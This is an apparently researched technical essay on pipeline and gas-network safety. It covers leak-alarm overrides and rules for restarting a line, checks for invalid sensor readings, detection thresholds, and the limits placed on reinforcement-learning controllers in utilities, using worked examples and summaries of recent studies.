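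The opposite mistake is also common. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automatic adviser 74.6 percent of the time when it was right and 68 percent of the time when it was wrong, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. When they rejected good advice, they missed their target by about twice as much, on average, as when they accepted it. An aid can improve work in general and still cause particular errors. *Automation* compared how people handled the same events with and without an aid. They did modestly better with it on ordinary events, but they overlooked things that it failed to point out.

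Adding a second person is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation had not reported and to follow its wrong directions. Training about these errors made people less likely to follow a wrong direction but no less likely to miss an unreported event. The two operators at San Pedro Bay made a different mistake, rejecting a correct alarm, so the finding does not apply directly. But their agreement should have given little reassurance, since both had the same screen, the same water problem and the same history of communication alarms.

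All these results call for caution because human factors researchers seldom repeat earlier studies. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)* (2025) looked at 550 studies in the field's leading journal and found that fewer than 9 percent set out to repeat earlier work. About three-quarters of those repeats shared an author with the original. Both the accidents and the experiments indicate that false alarms make people slower to act on true ones, but the size of the effect in a working control room is still a guess.

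### Should the line stop by itself?

The best argument for leaving the decision to people is that they sometimes know things no sensor measures. On April 8, 2025, the Keystone oil pipeline burst in a North Dakota field, about 1,650 feet from a pump station, according to PHMSA's *Failure Investigation Report* (2026). An employee at the site heard a "mechanical bang" and shut the line down within two minutes, according to a state official cited by Insurance Journal (2025). About 3,500 barrels still escaped, six times the loss at San Pedro Bay, so even a short delay matters on a line of that size.

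People can also recognize a faulty reading, as the analyst at Marshall did with the pressures from Niles. Needless shutdowns interrupt supplies, and on an oil line they can also damage the pipe, because each stop and start changes the pressure in it. The crack at San Pedro Bay grew through changes in pressure.

In the leaks at Marshall and San Pedro Bay, though, local knowledge mostly gave the crews reasons to keep pumping. The day operator on Platform Elly told investigators that a leak hadn't occurred to him "because it happens to us all the time." Giving the crews more authority would not have changed either accident. Marshall's staff already had full authority to stop the line and a ten-minute limit that required it, and Beta's had an instruction in red.

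The alternative is a pipeline that stops automatically on a leak alarm and stays shut until somebody has ruled out a leak. The San Pedro Bay pipeline already had automatic shutdown for the worst cases, as abnormally low pressure would stop all the pumps in less than five seconds, but smaller leaks were left to the crew. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites research that supports this kind of division, in which automation handles failures when time is critical and a person takes over in most other cases. But during a slow leak, people can use the extra time to gather evidence or to explain away the alarms, and the crew on Platform Elly did both.

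The timeline gives a rough estimate of how much pumping an automatic stop would have prevented. After the first alarm, the crew pumped for a total of about seven hours. If the pump had stopped at every alarm and the crew had restarted it just as often, with the same delays before each new alarm, it would have run for about an hour and a half. A ban on restarting until someone had ruled out a leak would have prevented that pumping too. The extra downtime would have been modest, because the line was idle for almost seven of the 14 hours anyway.

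The same arrangement would be much harder to justify at Enbridge, which received thousands of calls about alarms a year. A possible compromise is a timer that gives the crew, say, ten minutes to find a harmless cause, then stops the line unless somebody intervenes. Enbridge's ten-minute rule, by contrast, relied on a person to stop the pumps.

How well a timer works depends largely on what counts as ruling out a leak. At Marshall, the analyst could have canceled the timer the same way he dismissed the alarm, by calling the alarm false. A stricter test would accept only evidence that would probably have been different if there were a leak. Matching volumes at both ends of the line over a long enough period would qualify, but a clean platform or a search by flashlight would not. Even with a stricter test, a timer would not have helped at Main Pass, because there was no alarm to start it.

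### Stopping and restarting as different decisions

An override can move a pipeline towards a safer state or away from one, and the risks are very different. The Keystone employee moved the pipeline towards a safer state on his own judgment. If he had been wrong, the company would have lost some hours of revenue and learned of the mistake quickly. The crews who restarted pipelines at Marshall and San Pedro Bay made them less safe, and their mistakes did more damage the longer they went unnoticed.

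That difference is a good reason to have different rules for stopping and restarting. Anyone should be able to stop a line without proving that it leaks. Restarting after a leak alarm should require positive evidence that the pipe is intact, and preferably the agreement of someone who did not make the original diagnosis. A manager's approval alone is not enough, since a regional manager approved the third restart at Marshall.

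Turning off an alarm should be treated like restarting a line, although it can look like maintenance. Before a 2015 spill in Santa Barbara County, California, control-room operators for Plains All American Pipeline had switched off an alarm that would have signaled the leak. They then restarted the ruptured line without knowing it was leaking, according to Claims Journal (2016). At San Pedro Bay, PHMSA found that a superintendent had told a control-room operator to put the leak-detection software into "sleep" mode, which disables its alarms. Beta's procedures gave the superintendent no authority to direct the operator. Companies need this mode for instrument maintenance, when readings jump for reasons unrelated to the pipe, but they could make it expire after a set time and forbid it while a leak alarm is unresolved.

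The safest response is not always obvious. Shutting off gas to a city in January may endanger more people than a small leak in open country. Shutting down an oil line requires closing the valves as well as stopping the pumps.

Strict rules for restarting may also make crews slower to stop. Twice on the night of October 1, the crew on Platform Elly stopped the pump within about a minute of an alarm, perhaps because they knew they could soon start it again. If every restart had required a boat search and a call to a manager, they might have waited longer. An automatic stop avoids that problem because the crew doesn't have to decide whether to stop.

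## How software can tell that a reading is no longer valid

A bad reading can trigger an automatic shutdown of a sound pipeline or cause a regulator to send too much gas into a network. Software can reduce both risks by checking readings before anything acts on them. The simplest checks need only one gauge, while better ones need more gauges, a model of the network, or records of how it normally behaves.

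### Limits, duplicates and predictions

Software can apply range and rate limits using only the readings from a single gauge. If a low-pressure gas main normally stays between 8 and 14 inches of water column and never changes by more than 2 inches a minute, software can flag any reading that breaks either limit. This catches a sensor that drops to zero, but not one that freezes at 12 inches. A flagged reading must be an error if the instrument cannot produce that value, but otherwise it may be accurate and indicate an emergency.

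Duplicate sensors catch a frozen gauge. If two sensors disagree, there is a fault, but the disagreement doesn't show which sensor has it. With three, software can vote by taking the middle value, so one broken sensor cannot pull the result outside the range of the other two. Voting fails when one event affects several sensors at once. This is a common-mode failure, which also defeats paired regulators.

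A physical model predicts what a gauge should read from measurements taken elsewhere. For example, the pressure at a station should equal the pressure at a distant gauge plus the loss to friction in between, which engineers can calculate from the flow. The difference between the measured value *y* and the predicted value *ŷ* is called the residual:

*d* = *y* − *ŷ*

The software doubts the reading when the size of *d*, ignoring its sign, exceeds a threshold *h*.

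A learned detector bases its predictions on past data instead of physical equations. In *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks*, Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2025) used linear regression to predict each gauge's reading in a water network from the recent averages of all the others. They trained the detector on a period without faults and suggest a threshold slightly above the largest prediction error in that period. This method doesn't require knowing the roughness of every pipe, but the detector learns only the relationships that held during training.

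### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose that normal residuals are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 inches, and that a reading arrives every 15 seconds, or 5,760 times a day.

| Threshold | False alarms | Chance that one reading exposes a 1-inch error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 inches | 16 a day | 63% |
| 1.2 inches | One every 3 days | 25% |
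| 1.5 inches | One every 10 months | 5% |

These figures are for one gauge, so a company with 100 gauges would get 100 times as many false alarms. Real residuals can also stay large for hours, for example when the model underestimates demand on a cold evening. Software can wait for several large residuals in a row before raising an alarm, which removes brief false alarms but adds delay. It can also add up small residuals over time, which exposes a persistent error too small to cross the threshold in one reading.

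*Interpretable Graph–Temporal–Spectral Fusion for Precursor-Related Anomaly Detection in Underground Mine Sensor Networks* shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections in models tested on mine sensor data. The model with the lowest false-alarm rate, 0.14 percent, caught only 75 percent of the abnormal intervals. Another caught all of them but had a false-alarm rate of 0.42 percent, with 35 false alarms. A third also caught them all, with 14 false alarms, so a better model can reduce false alarms without missing more abnormal intervals.

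### A sensing line cut off from the main

Consider a small gas network with one station, where a program sets the valve. Two duplicate gauges at the station measure the pressure in an old main. A third gauge is on a new main some distance away. A crew isolates the old main while the station goes on feeding customers through the new one. The assumed numbers are:

- The setpoint is 12 inches, and the valve starts 30 percent open.
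- The isolated main loses half an inch of pressure a minute through small leaks.
- For each inch of error, the program opens the valve by 2 percentage points a minute.
- Each percentage point raises the pressure in the new main by 0.2 inches.
- Friction makes the distant gauge read 1 inch lower than the station.

| Minutes after isolation | Both old-main gauges | Valve opening | New-main gauge | Predicted station reading | Residual |
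|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 30% | 11.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 30.5% | 11.1 | 12.1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 32% | 11.4 | 12.4 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 38% | 12.6 | 13.6 | −3.6 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 48% | 14.6 | 15.6 | −6.6 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 62% | 17.4 | 18.4 | −10.4 |

The two gauges on the old main stay within the normal range for eight minutes, never break the rate limit, and agree with each other throughout. Voting among all three gauges would make matters worse, because the two on the dead pipe would outvote the one on the live pipe. Each location should therefore get one vote, however many gauges it has.

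With a threshold of 1.2 inches, the residual shows the disagreement just before two minutes, when pressure in the new main has risen by only about 0.3 inches. An ordinary high-pressure alarm there, set at 15 inches, would sound more than four minutes later.

The program can't tell from the residual which gauge is misleading, but it can find out by moving the valve and watching the response. If it closes the valve by 5 percentage points, the reading on any gauge on the live network should fall by about an inch. Readings from the old main keep falling at half an inch a minute whichever way the valve moves. A sudden change in demand could imitate one such response, so the program should repeat the movement a few times at irregular intervals.

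This test works even without a gauge on the new main, because a station gauge is suspect if its reading doesn't change when the valve moves. However, if the pressure is falling because customers are using more gas, closing the valve lowers it another inch for a short time. A purely mechanical regulator also cannot perform the test.

In a network with several stations, the other regulators would close as the pressure rose and might hold it near normal. The distant gauge would then hardly move. The residual would still pass 1.2 inches after about two and a half minutes, because the old-main gauges keep falling. The valve test would be harder to interpret, though, because the other stations would partly cancel each movement.

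### Drift that feedback conceals

A controller hides a sensor's drift by holding the reading at the setpoint, and feedback makes other faults harder to detect too, as *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes. In *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026), Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues simulated this problem with a current sensor that read 2 amperes too high in a device that uses electric current to make hydrogen from water.

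The software found the error by comparing the reading with what the control signal should have produced. That comparison works once the current has settled, and it requires the supply voltage, which the software has. The check is harder for a gas program, which has no data on how much gas customers are using. If a valve is open further than usual, the sensor may have drifted, or customers may be using more gas because the evening is cold. An independent pressure gauge or a flow meter can distinguish between the two.

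Very slow drift can also defeat a learned detector that retrains itself on recent data, because it comes to treat the drift as normal. Other detectors may mistake drift for a different problem. In *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025), each pressure sensor has its own detector, which does not communicate with the others and treats a gradual change as a sign of leakage. A utility could therefore send a crew to look for a leak when a gauge has only drifted. Comparing the gauge's readings with those of its neighbors would reduce that risk.

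### A model with the old pipes in it

In the worked example, the software detected the fault because it still assumed that the old and new mains were connected. The same outdated assumption causes false alarms whenever a crew separates two pipes on purpose and moves the sensing lines correctly. If staff respond by switching off the comparison during the job, they lose it when a mistake is most likely. Updating the map helps only if it includes the sensing lines, and the map used to plan the South Union Street project did not include them.

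Electricity researchers have worked on this problem because power companies often switch lines in and out. The software in *Adaptive State Estimation Under Topological Uncertainty in Unobservable Primary Distribution Systems* (2026) first infers the current layout from its measurements. If the layout has changed, the software adjusts its model before estimating anything else. Retraining for a new layout took 3,600 simulated scenarios, a tenth of the number used for the original layout. Gas companies would find this harder to copy because the software has to learn to recognize each layout from examples, and replacing a gas main may create intermediate layouts that nobody simulated.

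Power companies' records can also be wrong. According to *From Imperfect Signals to Trustworthy Structure* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2025), emergency repairs after storms may temporarily change connections and leave the records inconsistent. *Enabling Scalable Topology Inference in Distribution Systems via Constrained Multi-Source Inference* (2026) states that errors in these records usually affect only a few connections, so software can concentrate on the suspicious ones, although some remain ambiguous until somebody visits the site.

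### Too few gauges

Water companies typically have pressure sensors at only 3 to 7 percent of the junctions in their networks, according to *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025). Old low-pressure gas networks may have no better coverage. In 2018, the Merrimack Valley's control room had no readings from the sensing lines at Winthrop Avenue.

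A distant gauge gives a less certain prediction. If the standard deviation of the residual in the worked example were 1 inch instead of 0.3, keeping the same false-alarm rate would require a threshold of 4 inches. The software would then take more than four minutes to detect the fault, and by then pressure in the new main would be almost 2 inches too high.

Adding other kinds of gauges may not help software detect a bad reading. Mohandas Sivakumar, Segers and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Calibration and Reference-Free Drift Detection for Multi-Modal Sensor Systems*, predicted each sensor's readings on an outdoor monitoring device from those of the other sensors. They could reliably detect artificial drift in temperature and humidity, which the other sensors helped to predict, but had more trouble with air pressure. Their method also detected only that the sensors disagreed, not which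 one was faulty.

Where a company puts its gauges matters too. *Sensor placement for real-life water distribution networks* (2026) describes a way to choose gauge locations that let software reconstruct every flow and pressure, even if the properties of the pipes are uncertain. But the method assumes the network's layout is fixed, so closing a valve could leave the software with too little information to do this.

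### An emergency that resembles a broken sensor

Artelt and colleagues distinguished leaks from sensor faults by how many gauges were affected. A leak disturbs the readings of several gauges, while a broken sensor disturbs mainly its own. For each alarm, their software found the smallest change to the readings that would have prevented it, and a second program used that change to classify the alarm as a leak or a sensor fault.

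Leaks are harder to tell from sensor faults when the leak is small or gauges are sparse. In the larger test, the software recognized 91 percent of the alarms from small leaks. It had only two categories, so it labeled the other 9 percent as sensor faults. A control-room operator who trusted that label would ignore a real leak, as the crew at Marshall did when they trusted a human adviser's diagnosis.

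Sudden changes in demand cause the opposite mistake, false alarms. In *The impact of sensor placement on graph-neural-network-based leakage detection* (2026), they set off alarms before a simulated leak had begun. Gas companies have similar trouble. *Research on Detection Methods for Gas Pipeline Networks Under Small-Hole Leakage Conditions* attributes missed leaks and false alarms largely to changes in the surroundings and the complexity of the networks.

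A diagnosis of "sensor fault" should therefore trigger a check and leave the original alarm active. If a second gauge at the same place reads normally, the first sensor is more likely to be broken. If the second gauge also shows low pressure, the pipe needs attention, whether it is leaking or cut off.

### What recent tests measured

Luca, Simon-Várhelyi and colleagues (2025), in *Fault detection and diagnosis of the wastewater nitrate and nitrite sensors*, used a simulation of a treatment plant in Romania. They trained a detector on 40 days of normal operation, then introduced five kinds of fault into one sensor, one at a time. In one case they froze the sensor's reading exactly at the setpoint, so the controller registered no error. The detector could still detect this fault because it monitored about 20 other flows and concentrations.

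Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the setup most similar to a regulator's equipment in *A Novel Machine Learning Technique for Fault Detection of Pressure Sensor*. They injected gel into a pressure sensor's sensing line in a laboratory and trained a program to recognize the blockage from the pressure signal.

In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on fault-free runs of a simulated chemical plant and tested it on 20 disturbances. They reported ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen faulty period higher than a normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

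| Test | Faults introduced | Result | Changed layout or misplaced sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | Bias, drift, wrong gain, random error and freezing | 97.9% of faulty readings detected, no false alarms | Neither |
| Zhou and colleagues | Blocked sensing line | 99.4% of samples classified correctly | Neither |
| Artelt and colleagues, larger network | Noise, zero readings, offset, drift and leaks | 95% of sensor-fault alarms and 98% of leak alarms recognized | Some valves closed |
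| Ammar Khodja and colleagues | Changes in feed, temperature and reaction speed, sticking valves, and five undisclosed faults | Average ROC-AUC of 0.77 | Neither |

The low false-alarm rates are less reassuring than they look. The percentages published by Luca and colleagues imply that their test covered about 20 days of normal readings. A detector that averaged one false alarm a week would have about a 5 percent chance of giving none in that time. Zhou and colleagues' program makes a new judgment every 50 seconds. If it wrongly rejected 0.6 percent of normal samples, in line with its overall error rate, it would give about ten false alarms a day for each sensing line. Its samples also overlapped by half, so its reported accuracy may be inflated if overlapping samples ended up in both the training and test data.

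A detection method that works on one kind of data may not work on another. Luca and colleagues got their best results from an index that measures how far readings depart from their usual relationships. In *Label-free anomaly detection in wastewater treatment plants via enhanced independent component analysis*, the same kind of index completely missed a 15 percent bias in an ammonia sensor. In the chemical plant, the detector scored 0.92 on a sticking valve in the reactor's cooling system but 0.52, barely better than guessing, on a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling system.

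None of these tests connected a working sensor to the wrong pipe or cut off its pipe partway through a run. A blocked sensing line responds slowly, but one on an abandoned main can report that main's pressure promptly and correctly. Artelt and colleagues trained their classifier on one version of a water network and tested it on another with some valves closed and different demand. This is evidence that a modest change of layout does not necessarily ruin a classifier, but each version's layout stayed the same throughout.

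A power-grid test in *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (2025) gave the software the wrong status for two lines. This simulated an outdated map of the grid, with the sensors still in the right places.

There is also little reason to assume that a learned detector learns the layout. Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared the connections their detector had learned with 22 known physical links in the chemical plant. At most two of those links were among the detector's 30 strongest connections, while a simple calculation of which readings rose and fell together found six. To find out whether its detector would detect a sensing line connected to the wrong main, a company has to test that case, which it can do in simulation by disconnecting a pipe while the program is running.

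### What to do with a doubted reading

When a controller detects that a reading may be invalid, it can hold the valve in place, switch to another measurement, close the valve, or hand control to a person.

Holding the valve in position is quick and stops the error from growing. In the worked example, holding after two minutes would leave pressure in the new main only 0.4 inches too high. But customers use less gas later in the evening, and the pressure then climbs if the valve doesn't move. Holding therefore needs a time limit and independent protection against high pressure.

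The gas program could continue controlling pressure by switching to the new-main gauge, with a setpoint of 11 inches, if that gauge passes its own checks. Ait Ziane and colleagues instead subtracted the estimated error from the faulty reading, which restored the correct current in their simulation. This method suits a constant bias but not a dead main, where the error grows from 1.4 inches to more than 10 in six minutes and the reading contains no information about the live network.

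Extra checks can also make control worse. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated ventilation controlled by carbon dioxide sensors. A controller that used the raw readings, and held its last action when one was missing, made a different decision from an ideal controller 2.6 percent of the time. Using the median of the last three readings raised this to 6.3 percent, probably because it delayed the response. Neither difference had much effect on air quality or energy use. Room ventilation can tolerate a 15-minute delay in a decision, but that may be too long for a low-pressure gas network.

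Closing the valve protects a gas network from high pressure and is an easy choice if other stations can carry the load. If there is only one station, the program should first hold the valve in position, test it, and try the other gauge. It should close the valve only if pressure is dangerously high or no believable reading remains.

Closing the supply to a water network can itself be dangerous, because firefighters lose water and dirty groundwater can enter through leaks when pressure falls. Closing a valve quickly can also send a pressure surge through the pipes. For a while, it is usually safer to hold the pumps steady or control them by the level in a storage tank. At a wastewater plant, there may be even more time to respond. The worst fault that Luca and colleagues simulated raised energy use by 11 percent, so it was acceptable for their method to take 15 to 18 hours to settle on the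 type of fault.

Power systems leave much less time. Disconnecting a line shifts its load to other lines almost at once and may overload them, but leaving a short circuit connected can destroy equipment within seconds. Some protective relays, the devices that disconnect faulty lines, use voltage and current to calculate the distance to a short circuit. A blown fuse in the voltage sensor's wiring can produce a reading like that of a nearby short circuit. Engineers therefore program these relays to detect a lost voltage signal and block the distance calculation, while other relays that need only the current continue to protect the line.

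Handing over to a person works only if that person has time, evidence and a way to act, such as the remotely operated valves that the control room in Columbus lacked in 2018. A useful handover would show the conflicting readings, where each gauge is connected and whether its reading changed when the valve moved, and would leave the equipment in a state that stays safe until somebody responds. Learned controllers need the same arrangements. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues trained a reactor-cooling controller with temperature errors of 1 kelvin, and it could not stay below its limit when the errors were larger.

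## Learned controllers in utilities since 2018 and limits on their authority

In 2018, Google let a program directly control the cooling of several data centers (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Every five minutes, the program collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and temperature, and sent the best settings to the data center. An earlier version had only recommended settings, but staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Google put the energy savings at 12 percent when the program took over and about 30 percent nine months later.

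Google gave up some savings by restricting the program to a narrow range of settings. The program discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently, and a local control system checked the rest against its own limits. Staff could switch back to the ordinary rules at any time.

Researchers disagree about whether the data center program used reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a controller by trial and error. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) builds on the same method and calls it reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves the data centers out of its confirmed cases because the program may only have been a predictive controller. The distinction matters little here, since either kind of program chooses its actions from patterns in sensor data.

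### How training produces a controller

In reinforcement learning, a program receives an observation (a set of readings), chooses an action, and gets a reward, which is a number that scores the result. It starts by acting almost at random. Training then makes actions that lead to high rewards more likely. The program maximizes the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

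*G* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a learned controller for heating and cooling valves in buildings. The controller makes a decision every five minutes and uses a discount factor (*γ*) of 0.98, so a reward an hour later counts for about 78 percent as much as an immediate one.

The reactor-cooling controller that Montana and colleagues trained is a simple example. Its inputs are the tilt of a simulated submarine and two coolant temperatures, and its output is which of eight heaters, standing in for the reactor's power, to turn on. The reward is the number of heaters running, minus a fixed penalty if the temperature reaches its limit. With a penalty of 3, running all eight heaters above the limit would score 5 points a step, more than running four safely, but with a penalty of 10 it would score −2.

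Montana and colleagues used a simulator because random actions could damage real equipment. A simulator can also produce faults on demand. However, the controller may perform badly wherever the simulator differs from the real plant.

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the buildings they worked on, so they trained their program on the buildings' own records and retrained it every day. The previous control system had kept many settings almost constant, so their early models learned to predict energy use from other readings instead of from those settings. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this flaw. The team found it by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. A gas network controller with the same flaw could not detect a dead sensing line from its own valve movements, because it would never have learned how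 those movements normally affect the pressure.

### How training can hide a wrong reading

A simulator calculates the true pressure or temperature at every point. Unless the designer adds errors, the controller trains only on perfect readings, and its training does not teach it to discount faulty ones.

Montana and colleagues trained a controller with added errors of up to 1 kelvin, chosen to make the best action as unclear as possible. When the errors were larger than that, the controller still exceeded its limit, but it did better than one trained without added errors. An error of 1 kelvin is small compared with the error in a pressure reading from an abandoned main, which can be as large as the whole pressure of the network.

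The reward can also hide a fault. Suppose a gas controller keeps learning on a live network, with a reward of −(12 − *y*)², where *y* is the sensed pressure in inches of water column. If the sensor reads one inch low, holding the real pressure at 13 inches earns the best possible reward, zero. Holding it at the correct 12 inches earns −1, so further training reinforces the mistake. If the sensor is on a dead main, every valve position earns the same reward, and the controller learns that its valve has no effect.

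A simulator avoids this problem because it can calculate the reward from the true pressure even when the controller receives a false reading. Real equipment has no second source for the pressure unless somebody installs one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control* by Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025), a controller learned on a real engine in a laboratory, and the observation, the reward and the safety check all came from the same sensors in the cylinder.

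A reward can also measure the wrong thing even when every sensor is accurate. *From Data to Valves* does not reward its controller for using less energy than its target, because the controller could then have earned points by keeping a valve closed while the room became uncomfortable. The penalty for discomfort stops growing once the room is 2°C from its setpoint, so a large enough bonus for saving energy would always have outweighed it.

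Learned controllers usually train on a fixed pipe layout. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, includes a town water network in which the controller turns pumps on and off. A program called EPANET calculates the flows from a file describing the network. Demand follows realistic daily patterns, but the controller never trains with a main that a crew has shut off unless somebody edits the network during a run.

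In, say, one training run in 20, a designer could disconnect the main that holds the sensing line. The designer would base the reward on the true pressure in the rest of the network, and the controller would also need to receive another gauge's reading or its own past valve movements. This training may make the controller slower to open the valve when demand really does surge.

### What utilities run and what they only simulate

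The clearest example on a live gas network is in Britain, where the gas company SGN has tested automatic pressure control since 2019. According to Utility Week, the first trial fitted five existing regulators with devices to adjust their setpoints continuously, using pressure readings from elsewhere in the network. DNV's *Data-driven algorithms optimize gas pressure, detect faults, and enable low-carbon injection* describes the current project, in which machine learning schedules the setpoints and regulator stations apply them automatically.

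SGN's *Smart gas grid trial delivers significant cut in methane emissions* (2025) reports on a six-month trial in five regions of southern England. Utonomy's software adjusted pressures as demand and weather changed, and lowered the average pressure at regulators by up to 31 percent. Pipes leak less at lower pressure, and SGN projected a 16 percent cut in leakage wherever it installs the equipment. Pressure never fell below the legal minimum. SGN published no results for false readings or for pressures that were too high.

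Utonomy planned to sell the system from August 2025, but the wider project was still a trial in late 2026. Ofgem, Britain's energy agency, extended it to December 31, 2026, in a letter titled *Intelligent Gas Grid Project Direction Change Request* (2026). The remaining work includes trials on larger networks and about 40 monitors at points where pressure is lowest. These monitors could supply the second reading that the Winthrop Avenue regulators lacked, if the software uses them to check the regulators. Wales & West Utilities, another gas company, describes in *Smart Pressure Control* trials of the same technology to make room in its pipes for biomethane.

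Learned heating controllers have operated in individual houses. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested one for a month in an occupied house, where it could change only the thermostat's setpoint. It took less work to install than a conventional predictive controller, but starting it safely was difficult, and its model did not fully match the house. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes another controller, which learned in a simulation of an occupied house near Madrid before running the real heating.

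*On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Control for Optimal Energy Sharing and Temperature Regulation* (2025) proves that if the first controller keeps a district heating network stable, each improved version will too. The first controller comes from a model of the network, so the guarantee is useful only if that model is close enough to the real pipes.

### Faulty sensors in two real buildings

Luo and colleagues tested their program on the cooling plants of a university and a commercial building, for three months at each site. The program and the existing controller took turns, usually a day at a time, and the team compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Cooling used 9 percent less energy under the program at one site and 13 percent less at the other. This is a better test than Google's comparison with its own past performance, because conditions in a data center may change from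 year to year.

The team found sensors whose readings were stuck, jumped or were physically impossible. Some temperature sensors had drifted. When only one chiller (a machine that cools water) was running, its outlet temperature should have matched the temperature in the pipe it fed, but the two readings disagreed. Even well-calibrated sensors could differ slightly because they were in different places.

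The program learned to compensate for some of these errors, which a fixed regulator can't do. But a program that has learned to add one degree to a reading will keep adding it after a technician corrects the sensor, until it learns otherwise from new data. Luo and colleagues saw readings jump after a recalibration and recognized that such changes make learning harder.

Automatic checks caught many of the problems, and the software filled short gaps with earlier readings. The team discovered others only by watching the program closely or when the building's own system took control from it. The tests included only faults that happened to occur, not ones introduced deliberately, so the energy savings don't measure how the program would handle a sensor that failed at the worst moment.

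### Emergency valves in a gas network

Guo, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Development of a dynamic control and dispatching platform for natural gas pipeline*, trained a controller to respond to burst pipes, jammed valves and other emergencies. Its inputs are pressure, flow, valve position, gas quality and a measure of risk, and it can change pressures, flows and valve openings. The reward initially gives safety a weight of 0.6 and speed and energy use 0.2 each, and the weight on safety increases as the measured risk rises.

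In tests based on simulated emergencies and historical records, the controller responded in an average of 0.96 seconds. In the mildest of six levels of emergency, 99.0 percent of pressure and flow values stayed within their safe ranges, compared with 91.7 percent in the most severe. Guo and colleagues published no matching safety rates for human dispatchers or a rule-based system, so it is unclear whether 91.7 percent is good, but it is too low for the controller to be a network's only protection.

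They also tested the controller with faulty data:

| Condition | Average reward | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 95.2 | 8.5 seconds |
| 10% random noise | 88.5 | 18.7 seconds |
| 10% of data missing | 85.7 | 24.5 seconds |
| Sensor failure | 79.3 | 32.8 seconds |

The study does not specify how the sensor failed. A reading that disappears is much easier to handle than one that drifts or comes from the wrong main. The study gives a separate training time for each disturbance, so the controller seems to have trained with each one present. An unexpected failure could therefore have a larger effect.

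In another simulation, 30 percent of the remote stations lost contact during a severe emergency. The system used only the stations it could still reach and took cautious steps such as closing the main valve upstream. This response is sensible when data is missing, but a false reading that arrives on time would not trigger it.

The software gives a short explanation with each major decision. In Guo and colleagues' example, upstream pressure has dropped suddenly, and the software recommends opening a valve to 75 percent to protect customers' supply. A pressure sensor without enough power, like those at Milpitas in 2010, could lead the software to give the same explanation and recommendation.

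The system ran for six weeks on a real 12-kilometer branch line alongside human dispatchers, and it only made suggestions. This was a safe way to begin, but Guo and colleagues do not report how often the dispatchers agreed with the system, or which of the two was right when they disagreed.

### Small setpoint changes on an offshore platform

Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues gave their controller less authority in *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression* (2026). Their simulated offshore platform has several groups of compressors that share pipes, so changing the pressure in one group disturbs the others. The learned controller receives 28 values and can make small changes to five setpoints. Conventional controllers still move the valves, and separate control loops protect the compressors from surge, a violent reversal of flow.

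In a test that increased the flow of gas by 20 kilograms a second, a learned controller reduced the total deviation from the desired pressures and flow by about 54 percent compared with fixed setpoints. It nearly matched a predictive controller that needed 55 times as much computing time.

But it also exceeded the compressors' temperature limits more often than either alternative. It had 80 to 90 percent more violations than the predictive controller, even though every setpoint change was within its permitted size. High temperatures only reduced the reward, so better pressures could make up for some overheating. Torraca Neto and colleagues concluded that real use would require firm limits or a filter that blocks unsafe actions.

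The tests did not include sensor noise or faults. Keeping the conventional controllers protects the platform from some of the learned controller's mistakes, but not if the conventional controllers themselves receive a false reading.

### What a bounded setpoint can prevent

In a gas network with one station, for example, a conventional regulator holds the pressure at the station. A learned program reads a gauge at the far end of the network and adjusts the regulator's setpoint to keep the pressure there at 8 inches or more. Friction lowers the pressure by 3 inches along the way, so the normal setpoint is 11 inches. The utility lets the program choose any setpoint from 9 to 14 inches and change it by at most half an inch every ten minutes.

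| Fault | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Far gauge drops to zero | Raises the setpoint to 14 over an hour | 14 inches at the station |
| Far gauge freezes at 12 inches | Lowers the setpoint to 9 over 40 minutes | Only 6 inches at the far end |
| Regulator's sensor reads 1 inch low | Lowers the setpoint to 10 | Correct pressure, 11 inches |
| Regulator's sensing line is on a dead main | Lowers the setpoint to 9 | Regulator opens fully |

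When the far gauge falsely reads zero, the program raises the pressure, but the upper limit keeps the increase to 3 inches. The lower limit is less effective, because 6 inches may be too low to keep pilot lights burning. Raising it to 11 inches would protect customers on a cold evening, but would also prevent the program from reducing pressure and leakage when demand is low.

When the regulator's sensor is faulty, the program does better than the regulator would alone, because it detects the extra inch at the far end and lowers the setpoint to compensate.

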